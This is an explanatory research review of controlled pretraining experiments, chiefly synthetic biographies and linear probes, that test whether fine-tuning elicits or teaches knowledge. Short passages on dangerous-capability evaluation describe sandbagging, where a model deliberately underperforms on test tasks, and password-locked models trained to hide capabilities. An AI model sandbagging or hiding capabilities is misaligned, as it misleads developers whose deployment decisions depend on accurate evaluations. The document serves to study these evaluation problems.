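# Controlled pretraining experiments that fix what a model could already know

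## Elicited or newly learned: the question and the designs that answer it

In a controlled pretraining experiment, researchers decide, or at least establish, what a language model could have learned before fine-tuning. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, called the corpus. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. The model either imitates example answers or, in reinforcement learning, produces its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones.

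Fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's score on a task, either through elicitation, where training brings out knowledge or skill the model already had, or through new learning, where training supplies something the model lacked. For most models, nobody can say which happened, because pretraining corpora run to hundreds of billions of tokens or more, few developers publish them, and nobody has read one in full. Controlled pretraining experiments avoid this problem by controlling what goes into the pretraining data, so the experimenter knows whether it included the relevant knowledge.

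### Why the scores cannot decide

Suppose a model scores close to zero on a test of short chemistry questions. After a researcher fine-tunes it on 50 questions with answers, it gets 70% of fresh questions right. Perhaps the pretraining corpus included chemistry textbooks and the model already knew the material, but replied in prose where the grader wanted a formula. Fifty examples are plenty to fix that. Or perhaps most of the questions require one procedure, such as balancing equations, and the 50 examples taught it. Both explanations fit the scores. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one to a tester who sees only the model's behaviour.

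A large gain from few examples seems to point to elicitation, since fifty questions can hardly contain a chemistry course. Donoway and colleagues give the reasoning behind this intuition. If a learner is considering 1,024 equally likely rules for a task and sees one example that only one of them fits, its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to zero, even though a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average. A pretrained model may be in a similar position. "What is 2 + 2?" has several valid replies ("4", "2 × 2", "a simple addition problem"), and one example is enough to show which kind the task calls for.

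Some skills are simple enough to teach in a few examples. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay on testing models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when "2024" appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this from direct training. The number of examples a model needs is therefore weak evidence of whether a skill was elicited or newly learned, without some idea of how much the task requires. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring excess description length (EDL) instead, which is the number of bits of generalizable information a model absorbs from its fine-tuning data.

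The type of training does not settle the matter either. It is common to think of imitation as bringing out what is there and of reinforcement learning as discovery. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject this. Demonstrations from a stronger model can carry behaviour that the student would never have produced. Reinforcement learning, for its part, often includes a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. If p₀ is the pretrained model's probability for an answer y to a prompt x, R the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the optimal result of training is

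q(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β)

Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the right answer starts with probability 0.001 and a common wrong answer with 0.5, so the right answer is 500 times less likely. If their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of right to wrong by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the right answer ends up about 44 times more likely than the wrong one. A tester who drew 100 samples before training would probably never have seen the right answer, even though training only reweighted answers the model could already give.

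A language model gives every string of text a nonzero probability, so "could already give" needs a limit. Li and Liu limit it to what the model produces within a finite budget of sampling and search. This is sensible, but it makes the border between elicitation and new learning depend partly on the size of that budget.

### Dangerous capabilities

Developers test their models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, and base release decisions on the results. In the usual procedure, as Redwood Research describes it, the developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a safer task that resembles the dangerous one, tries to get the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates. Getting the best performance is the most important step because the result is meant as an upper bound.

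That step can go wrong in two ways. If elicitation falls short, the developer underestimates the model, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that this could lead to catastrophic deployment decisions. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. The opposite error is to train the model on the dangerous task itself and then mistake a skill it has just learned for one it already had. Developers can guard against this by training on tasks that differ from the test tasks. However, Redwood Research points out that a model that deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") might do so only on the test tasks, where the training would not correct it.

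The distinction still matters when a model's weights are public and anyone can fine-tune it. A taught skill can do as much harm as an elicited one, but the two may require different resources. Donoway and colleagues argue that a latent capability may take very little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could do it, whereas anyone teaching an absent capability must first obtain the information. *Bits That Count*, a companion study of the same measure, draws the same contrast between a model that knows how to do something dangerous and one that truly lacks the ability.

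### Weak supervisors and strong students

The question also came up in research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up an analogy at OpenAI in which a small model plays the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

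PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60%, a ceiling at 90% and a student at 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR above zero means that the student outperforms its supervisor, which the paper calls weak-to-strong generalization.

They explained why this should be possible in terms of elicitation. They argued that the supervisor need not teach the strong model anything because pretraining has already given it good representations of the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted.

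They also recognized a problem with this, which they called "pretraining leakage". The corpus consists largely of human writing, and humans can do the test tasks. For example, Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that the pretraining data of their GPT-4-series models contained, in some form, questions similar to the simple science questions in SciQ, one of the tasks. A student that has seen many such questions answered correctly needs little supervision to answer more. A future model with abilities beyond any human's would have no such text to learn from, and its knowledge might be harder to elicit, so the experimental results may be too optimistic. As a partial answer, they offered a proof of concept from computer vision, in which the student had learned from images alone and had never seen a class label during pretraining, but this did not remove the confound from the language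 tasks.

Later work casts doubt on the view that weak-to-strong training only elicits what the student already knows. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and reach 75%. It explores the possibility that the two models know different things, in which case some of what the student gains is new to it. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) presents a mathematical model with a similar split, in which pretraining gives the student the hard, general skills and the teacher adds specialized ones.

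Pretraining matters to the effect. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two openly available models. The student began to beat its supervisor only after the earliest snapshots. This result cannot isolate leakage, because a later snapshot has better representations in general and has also seen more text resembling the task. Separating the two would require controlling what the corpus contained.

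### Four states of a piece of knowledge

A model can "already have" knowledge in more than one sense. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with the right town but can't answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" The fact is *stored*, meaning the model can reproduce it in the wording or context in which it saw it. A stored fact is also *extractable* if the model can answer a question about it after fine-tuning on questions about other people. The fine-tuning questions must be about other people because one about Lincoln could teach the model the answer.

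Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, similarly distinguish facts a model never encoded from facts it encoded but cannot recall, and stress that accuracy scores don't separate the two. To test for encoding in models whose training corpus is secret, they show the model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the fact and check whether it can supply the rest. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one such context. It counts as known only if the model answers correctly under every rephrasing they try, including the reversed question. Their tests involve no fine-tuning, so a fact the model cannot recall in them may still be extractable with fine-tuning.

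Finally, a model may have learned something and then been trained not to show it. Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish *possessing* a capability from *exhibiting* it. A model possesses a capability if some prompt can bring it out without itself providing the capability. For example, the prompt can tell the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. They add that it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt nobody has tried might bring it out.

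| State | Completes the original sentence | Answers a question before fine-tuning | Answers it after fine-tuning on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | No | No | No |
| Stored but not extractable | Yes | No | No |
| Extractable | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Learned, then suppressed | Not by default | Not by default | Depends on whether fine-tuning undoes the suppression |

Lucky guesses aside, a wrong answer before fine-tuning is compatible with every row. A wrong answer afterwards is still compatible with three of them, so failed fine-tuning does not prove that the model lacked the knowledge. Definitions of elicitation disagree about the second row. If further training makes such a fact usable, Li and Liu's criterion favours calling this creation, because the answer was previously out of reach, but a check of the corpus would show that the model had already been trained on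 the fact. The scheme also fits facts better than skills, because no single sentence in a corpus contains a skill such as balancing equations.

### Five ways to obtain ground truth

*Planting* means inventing facts, writing them into a synthetic corpus and pretraining a model on it from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with biographies of imaginary people. The experimenter controls whether each fact appears, how often and in what words. Another advantage of such biographies, according to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), is that if no fact follows from any other, a correct answer has to come from recall rather than reasoning. How realistic these experiments are remains an open question, because the corpora are narrow, the models are small, and knowing an imaginary person's birthplace is very different from being competent in chemistry.

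The opposite design, *removing*, deletes one domain from a real corpus and pretrains on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology with possible weapons uses, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what was left, and compared them with a model that had the same architecture and number of training tokens but an unfiltered corpus. The comparison shows what the deleted text contributed, in a setting much closer to ordinary practice. However, filtering cannot guarantee that the knowledge is completely absent. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little, but any filter lets some documents through, and a model may be able to work out part of the missing material from neighbouring subjects. Deleting too much also removes harmless knowledge.

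With *suppressing*, the experimenter trains a model to hide a capability it already has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Experimenters can then use the password to prove that the capability is present and measure how good it is, which gives a target for any method that tries to recover it without the password. In ordinary safety-trained models, by contrast, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning uncovers a hidden ability or teaches it again. The design does not test capabilities the model never had. As Redwood Research notes, all these models underperform because a developer made them, and a model that came to hide its abilities in some other way might respond differently.

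*Dating* means ending the corpus at a fixed date, so that the model cannot have learned about anything later. The talkie project trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie*, its announcement, calls such models "contamination-free by construction" and proposes testing whether one can learn to program without any prior exposure to digital computers. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page also lists a modern twin with the same architecture and training compute. A cutoff date rules out many topics at once, but only if the texts are dated correctly. A commentary on the release, also titled *Introducing talkie*, mentions two leaks: later text that slips into the corpus, and modern language models that help with the fine-tuning and bring in later knowledge. Old books also contain plenty of logic and mathematics, so the model may already know much of what a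 new topic requires.

*Searching* needs no new pretraining run. Where a developer has published the corpus, researchers can search it for the test questions or the knowledge behind them. This is the only one of the five designs that examines what an existing model was actually trained on. A match proves exposure, though the model may have learned nothing from it. Finding no match proves less, because the corpus may contain the material in another form. Allen-Zhu and Li made this point about filtering. A corpus without the question about Lincoln's birthplace may still contain one about where he grew up, or the same question in French or broken English.

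## Synthetic biographies: when fine-tuning can extract a memorized fact

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models memorized the biographies almost perfectly. Whether fine-tuning could then extract the facts depended on how the text presented them, and even on what the corpus contained about other people.

### The invented people

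Every person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew all of these attributes except city of work independently and at random, from lists such as 200 US cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies. Everyone works in the city where their employer has its headquarters. A model that has not learned one of the five random attributes can only guess it, and a guess at a birth city would be right about once in 200 tries.

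The program then wrote a six-sentence biography averaging 73 tokens, with one sentence for each attribute. It picked each sentence from about 50 templates, so one person "spent her early years in" a city and another "celebrates his birth in" one. In the basic dataset, *bioS single*, each person has one biography and the attributes always come in the same order, starting with the birth date. The full name appears only in the first sentence, and the other five use a pronoun.

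Text from templates is monotonous, so Allen-Zhu and Li also made a more realistic dataset, *bioR*, about the same people. They gave each person's six attributes to Llama, Meta's language model, and asked for a short biography, repeating the request until the result contained all six. Llama varied the order of the facts and added details they had not supplied. For example, one biography said that a woman was a vice president at Procter & Gamble and had a husband and three children.

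The models use the GPT-2 architecture with a newer way of encoding word positions. The models trained on bioS have 124 million parameters, and those trained on bioR have 302 million. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model with 682 million parameters to check whether size mattered. They pretrained the smallest model on bioS single for about 540 passes through the dataset, far more repetition than ordinary text gets, to make sure it memorized everything.

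Allen-Zhu and Li used six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They fine-tuned the model on the questions about half the people and tested it on the questions about the other half, counting only exact matches as correct. The first half teaches the model how to respond to a question. The model has seen a biography of each person in the test half but no questions about them, so fine-tuning cannot have taught it the answers.

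### The failure

After pretraining on bioS single, the model predicted an attribute's first token more than 99% of the time when given the biography up to that point. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, then produced nearly perfect answers about the training half but almost no correct answers about the test half. The best test accuracy that Allen-Zhu and Li report for bioS single in their main comparison is 9.7%, averaged over the six attributes, using a lighter method of fine-tuning. For bioR it is 10.0%. Always giving the most common answer would average about 3%, mostly from answering "New York" to questions about the city of work.

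Accuracy varied widely by attribute. The model got 33% of birth dates right, which leaves an average of about 5% for the other five attributes. Birth dates did better because they always come first. The model has only the person's name to predict the date from, so it has to associate the date with the name.

The model has an easier way to predict the later attributes than from the name alone. The birth date, birth city, university and major all come before the employer in the biography. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, which give more than 13 million combinations, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with somebody else. The model can therefore predict the employer from the date and city and ignore the name. This works for continuing the biography, but not for answering a question that contains only the name.

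Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", and linear probes of the model's internal activations support their account. Their account also fits the results for city of work, which was generally the hardest attribute to extract in the bioS datasets. The employer determines the city, so once the employer appears in the text, a model can predict the city without linking it to the person. Sentence order does not explain everything, since the model still got two thirds of the birth dates wrong.

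### Other explanations for the failure

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether fine-tuning had destroyed knowledge that was accessible after pretraining, since models often forget earlier material when they train heavily on something new. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of additional ones. This is the lighter method that gave the 9.7%. Even when they varied the number of added weights widely, accuracy on the test half was only slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning.

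Limited capacity or too little training probably doesn't explain the failure either. The largest model had almost 7,000 parameters for each person and was trained on the biographies 1,350 times, and fine-tuning still failed. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with a billion-parameter model and biographies of 20 million people.

The failure might also reflect badly chosen settings. For ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers tried three learning rates and two strengths of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), and reported the combination that did best on the test questions. Choosing settings this way inflates the score, which would be cheating if they were claiming a success but is the right approach for a claim of failure.

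The biography experiments did not vary how well the model knew the facts in the fine-tuning questions. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*) found in a synthetic setting that fine-tuning on well-known facts improves a model's answers to other questions. Fine-tuning on poorly encoded facts makes the model give wrong answers to questions it could otherwise get right, even though it saw all of these facts in pretraining. This could partly explain the failure on bioS single, but no other set of questions would have been better, because everyone has the same kind of biography.

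GPT-2 reads from left to right, and a model that sees the text on both sides of a gap might not depend on the order of the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a variant of BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. It trained for almost twice as long as the GPT-2 model and did well on birth dates and majors, but poorly on the other facts, even when the biographies were more varied. This seems to be because the model can often guess a hidden word from the words next to it. If it has to fill in "Bellevue", the state abbreviation "WA" is a better clue than the person's name. But the day, month and year of a birth date don't help predict each other, and many majors are a single word, so the model has to use the name for those. GPT-2 learned a different shortcut, which had the same effect on extraction.

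### Rewriting the biographies

If the fixed text allows the model to ignore the name, varying the text should help. Allen-Zhu and Li tried three kinds of knowledge augmentation: writing several biographies of each person from different templates, shuffling the order of the sentences, and replacing every pronoun with the full name. They kept the architecture and the length of training the same, so a person with five biographies got about the same total exposure as a person with one. The model saw each of the five versions about 108 times, compared with about 540 times for a single version.

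| Biographies in pretraining (bioS) | Correct answers about the test half |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% |

With five varied biographies per person, fine-tuning goes from almost never extracting the fact to almost always extracting it. Sentence order seems to matter more than wording. Shuffling the same six sentences five times works much better than rewording them five times in the original order, presumably because rewording leaves the birth date and birth city before the employer, where the model can use them to predict it. Translating the biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%, so variety across languages also helps.

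Shuffling the order of attributes in a single biography made extraction worse. Each person still has one fixed text, so the model can still use earlier attributes as a shortcut to predict later ones, but the birth date no longer always comes right after the name. Adding a second version in a different order makes the shortcut unreliable.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeating the full name, which puts it directly next to every fact, also helps. *How do language models learn facts?*, which builds on their dataset, reports that the benefit is mainly limited to text that is neither shuffled nor very diverse. Where the order already varies, pronouns probably work almost as well.

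Longer training may not make up for a lack of variety. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied this in *Facts in Stats* with a much simpler corpus, in which 100 pairs of tokens stand for facts and ten random patterns of filler tokens stand for contexts. They varied how many of the ten contexts each fact appeared in and tested a four-layer model on the remaining ones. The effect of variety depended on how the contexts differed from each other. In some arrangements, a model that had seen each fact in very few contexts never learned to recall it in new ones, however long the training. This is consistent with the biography experiment, where 1,350 passes did not help. Variety also slowed learning at first, and when training was short, a moderate amount worked best.

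*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves a related result for a simplified model. This model stores a fact together with the phrase that expressed it, such as "was born in" or "hails from", and fine-tuning connects the question format to these phrases. A fact absent from the fine-tuning data becomes extractable if fine-tuning covered enough of the phrases. This is more likely when pretraining used several phrases for each fact or when there are more fine-tuning questions. If fine-tuning covered too few phrases, the fact remains stored but can't be extracted.

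Poor coverage can't explain the failure on bioS single, though. It has about 50 sentence templates for each attribute and 50,000 people in the training half, so the fine-tuning data covers every template many times. The proof assumes sentences with one fact each, where the model has no earlier details to use in place of the name. It describes a second way extraction can fail, which may matter more for real text, where there are far more than 50 ways to phrase a fact.

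The practical advice from the biography experiments was to rewrite important but rare material before pretraining. A small model can do this, since it can paraphrase facts it hasn't memorized. *AFCS* (2026) presents a recent rewriting method and tests it on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The method outperformed an earlier one by 6 to 8 percentage points on subjects with the least-read pages, but its advantage was close to zero on the most popular subjects. This would be expected if popular subjects already appear in many wordings.

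### Adding questions to pretraining

In the experiments so far, the model was trained on questions only after pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the pretraining corpus contains all the biographies together with questions and answers about half the people. The test was the same as before, and the training text still included one biography and no questions for each person in the test half. The model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about these people on bioS and 77.7% on bioR. Rewriting the biographies made little further difference.

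Allen-Zhu and Li tracked the model's accuracy on biographies and questions during training, separately for the two halves, and found that it rose in an unexpected order. The model first learned to answer the questions about the training half. Its accuracy on those people's biographies rose next, so it apparently learned facts about them from the questions before recognizing the same facts in the biographies. It took considerably longer to learn the biographies of the test half, and it learned to answer questions about those people last.

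Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers and then consults the textbook. The method probably works because a question contains the person's name and none of their other attributes, so the model has to connect the requested attribute with the name to answer it. The model can then store the remaining biographies in the same way.

Questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens in the mixture, and a larger share gave better results. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the original Llama got only 2% of its tokens from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The small share of questions in ordinary web text may not have as strong an effect.

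Other papers have found the same advantage. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports about 80% on unseen questions after joint training on biographies and questions, with models of 20 to 210 million parameters. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 invented people and three normally pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the biographies, either mixed with the questions or in a separate stage before them. Both versions stored the biographies equally well, but the mixed version scored more than 38 percentage points higher on questions about the test half.

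Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the internal state that a model forms just before it produces an attribute. When a model trains on biographies and questions together, this state becomes more similar across the two kinds of text. When it trains on them one after the other, the states remain different, and a question does not lead the model to the stored fact. The model trained in separate stages also relied more on the whole preceding text of the biography, the shortcut that Allen-Zhu and Li had described.

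Training on biographies mixed with many questions may make facts easier to extract but leave the model room for fewer of them. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on biographies and questions that contained the same facts. As a baseline, they used a separate vocabulary for each format, so that the tokens gave no indication that the two had anything in common. Ordinary joint training did worse than this baseline. They conclude that the formats competed for the model's limited capacity, although the model could in principle have stored each fact once.

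### Help from other people's biographies

On the internet, some people have dozens of biographies and most have one at best. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities. Each celebrity had five biographies with different wording and sentence order. The original 100,000 people, now called the "minority", kept one biography each, with its sentences in random order. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained the model on both groups, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities, and tested it on the minority.

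Adding the celebrities raised accuracy on the minority from 4.4%, the result for one shuffled biography in the table above, to 86.8%. On bioR, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The text about the minority was the same in both conditions and none of the fine-tuning questions were about them, so the improvement came entirely from text about other people.

When Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned on half of the minority and tested on the other half, the results were almost the same as with the celebrity questions. The decisive change must therefore have happened in pretraining. Ghosal and colleagues' result would suggest instead that the celebrity questions are better fine-tuning material, since the model knows the celebrities well. Linear probes also support the pretraining explanation, because they show that the model had linked the minority's attributes more directly to their names.

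The kind of additional text also matters. In a control experiment on bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li left out the celebrities and took half of the pretraining text from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books. This improved the model's English, but it still struggled to answer questions about the invented people. The celebrities' biographies also helped less when their format differed from the minority's, either because only the minority's kept the fixed order or because the minority's repeated the full name while the celebrities' used pronouns. The model seems to have learned a way of storing one kind of text and applied it to similar text, rather than acquiring a general ability to extract facts.

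*Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) offers a theory that might explain this. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on new facts, such as that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and found that the models could then infer what language people speak in his city. They propose that pretraining builds reusable mechanisms for retrieving facts when the model encounters a consequence of something it has already learned. As the theory predicts, the models failed to generalize if all the consequences came before the facts in training. The celebrity biographies may have had a similar effect, because a second biography of someone the model has already learned about can train it to retrieve attributes from a name, but Feng and colleagues did not test this case.

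The celebrity effect means that whether fine-tuning will extract facts about a person also depends on the rest of the corpus, so an experimenter may know every sentence about that person and still be unable to predict the result. The same might happen when researchers delete a subject from a real corpus. If a few documents slip through the filter, the model may store what they contain, but training will have lacked the varied neighbouring text that would have made it extractable. Tests would then underestimate what the model has stored.

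### Failed fine-tuning and missing knowledge

Fine-tuning can sometimes teach a model to use facts it memorized by rote. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) took language models that had been through ordinary pretraining and made them memorize invented facts, each written only as a name, a meaningless symbol and another name. The symbol stood for a relation such as "mother", but nothing in the text revealed this. After 20 passes over 100 such facts per relation, a model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about them. After a single pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, using one wording of the question, its accuracy on facts left out of fine-tuning reached 76%. All eight models they tried, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially.

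For facts about the authors of books, more repetition helped. A model trained on the list three times before fine-tuning scored 35% on new wordings of the question, and one trained on it 20 times scored 98%. In the biography experiments, by contrast, repeating the same text hundreds of times did not improve extraction.

Two differences could account for this. Wu and colleagues' models had already read a great deal of real text, which might have served the same purpose as the celebrities. Their facts also came one at a time, so the model had only the name and the symbol to go on and had to link the fact to the name, with no shortcut through other attributes. The second explanation looks more likely, because Zhang and colleagues' models had also read real text and still did badly when they learned fixed six-sentence biographies first and questions later. Giving both kinds of text to the same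 model would test this directly.

Fine-tuning can therefore extract memorized facts in some conditions and not in others, and a tester who does not know the corpus cannot tell which conditions apply. Suppose a tester received the bioS single model with no information about its training. The tester could fine-tune it on 300,000 correct answers about 50,000 people, try many settings, and still get less than 10% accuracy for everyone else. The tester could then reasonably conclude that the other people's biographies were not in the training data, when all of them were. Prompting the model with the beginning of a biography would reveal the mistake immediately, but the tester would need the original text.

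Large models have a milder form of the same problem. Calderon and colleagues, who did use original passages, found that versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the tested facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts without reasoning first. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found across eleven models that some facts are "inert", meaning the model can recall them but fine-tuning cannot build on them.

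Success is much easier to interpret than failure, at least with invented people. When a model names the right employer out of 263 for thousands of people it has never seen questions about, it must have got the information from their biographies.

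## Linear probes and fine-tuned question answering compared

A model that still can't answer after fine-tuning may lack the fact, or may have stored it in a form it can't use to answer questions. A linear probe looks for the fact in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the model computes at each token. In the smallest biography model, each list has 768 numbers. For each possible answer, such as each of the 263 employers, the probe multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers choose the weights using some people's known employers, then test the probe on other people.

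Probing leaves the pretrained language model almost unchanged. If a probe can recover a fact from the model before any fine-tuning, the model already encoded it, and a later improvement in its answers looks like elicitation.

Planted facts make a good test of probing. With real people, a probe could succeed even when the model has stored nothing about them. For example, it could learn from other Italians in its training set that someone called Giovanni is more likely than most people to have been born in Italy. Allen-Zhu and Li drew names and attributes independently, so an invented person's name doesn't predict their birthplace or employer. They also knew that every fact was in the corpus and that the model could complete the biographies, so a probe that fails on these models has missed information the model stored.

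### Probing along the biography

The first of their two methods, position-based probing, gives the model a biography and takes the final layer's hidden state at six points, each just before one of the attributes first appears. In "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", the point is the word "at". The probe is trained to predict all six attributes from each point, giving 36 tasks. One task is to predict the employer at the words "was born on", long before the biography mentions it.

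Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear" because they also allow a small change to the model's embedding layer, the table that turns each token into its first list of numbers. The change has rank 2, so each token gets two adjustable numbers that shift its list along two directions shared by all tokens. This adds about 102,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 38.6 million in the table itself. The rest of the language model stays frozen. Raising the rank to 4 made little difference.

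For the model trained on one biography per person in a fixed order, the probe predicted the first token of the employer's name about 2% of the time from the earlier points and 99.5% of the time from the token just before the name. Several companies may share a first token, so 2% is probably close to guessing. With five biographies per person in varied wording and order, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes at the first point, when the model had processed only the person's name and an opening phrase. Predicting complete attributes was harder, especially long ones such as university names.

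Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that varied text leads the model to store each fact with the person's name, while a single fixed text leads it to spread the knowledge across the biography.

The sudden jump from 2% may also occur because the model doesn't work out the employer until the sentence requires it. Just before the major, the model has already processed the birth date and birth city, which are almost always enough to identify the person, yet the probe still can't predict the employer. A lack of identifying information therefore can't fully explain the jump. Timing can't fully explain it either, because a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" requires the employer, and the fine-tuned model still gets it wrong.

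### Facts that always come in pairs

To test more directly whether the model was using one attribute to predict another, Allen-Zhu and Li made a dataset in which the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The order of these three pairs and the wording of the sentences varied. They then grouped the probe's predictions by which of the other five attributes had already appeared.

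Predictions of the second attribute in each pair depended heavily on whether the first had appeared, even when each person had several varied biographies. Increasing the number to five weakened this dependence but did not remove it. Varying the rest of the text is apparently not enough if two facts always come in the same order.

The city of work is easy to explain because the employer determines it. The university and major are harder to explain. About 333 people share each university and their majors are random, so the university alone gives almost no information about the major. The model must be combining it with something else, most likely the name. The birth date is much more informative, since only two or three people share each one.

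The two sentences of a pair seem to stay next to each other, so the only probing point between the university and the major is just before the model produces the major. This timing could explain some of the improvement. The poor answers to questions about the city of work are separate evidence that the model does not link that attribute directly to the name.

### Probing from the name alone

In query-based probing, the input is only a person's full name between a start marker and an end marker, without the biography. The probe predicts the six attributes from the final layer's hidden state at the end marker. A bare name is unlike anything in the pretraining text, so Allen-Zhu and Li allow a larger, rank-16 change to the embedding layer, with about 816,000 trainable parameters. Increasing the rank to 64 brought no important benefit.

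Like a question to the fine-tuned model, this probe has only the name to go on. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the two methods' accuracies were closely correlated across their datasets. Both were low for single fixed biographies and rose as the biographies became more varied. The same pattern appeared with the biographies that Llama had written. The position-based results also fit:

| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers after fine-tuning | Result of position-based probing |
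|---|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% | Employer predictable only from the token just before it |
| Five with different wording, in the fixed order | 41% | Attributes predictable earlier than with one biography |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% | Attributes predictable earlier than with one random order |
| One in a random order, plus the celebrities' biographies | 86.8% | Attributes often predictable earlier than without the celebrities |
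| Five with different wording, each in a random order | 96.6% | All six predictable from the first point |

The agreement between fine-tuning and the probe is informative because the two methods work so differently. Fine-tuning changes the model to produce answers as text, while the probe fits a classifier to a nearly unchanged model. If fine-tuning had failed only because it damaged the model or used bad settings, the probe should still have found the facts. The probe also failed, which suggests that pretraining never linked the facts to the name in an accessible way.

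The scores are not fully comparable, though. The probe picks from a list, while the fine-tuned model has to produce every token of the answer. For birth dates, the probe predicts only the month, because there are more possible dates than people in its training set and many dates would have no training example. A correlation between average scores also doesn't show that the two methods succeed on the same people.

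Allen-Zhu and Li also compared probing with question answering in the bidirectional, BERT-like model. After each question, they put one blank for each token of the answer, which revealed the answer's length. Even with this help, the model did well only on birth dates and majors. Query-based probing again correlated strongly with question answering, so the agreement is not limited to models that read from left to right.

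On the single fixed biographies, position-based probing can identify the employer just before the name appears, while the other two methods almost always miss it. But at that point the model would complete the sentence correctly anyway, so the probe adds little to what a tester could learn by giving the model the original text.

### Whether the probe learns the answer itself

A probe is also a trained model, and it might learn a task from its own training labels without recovering much from the hidden states. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the same probe a task with random labels. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task assigns each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. "Love" might always count as a preposition. The language model has no reason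 to represent these labels, so any success should be the probe's own work. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high score is weak evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as probes with more layers but more selective, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

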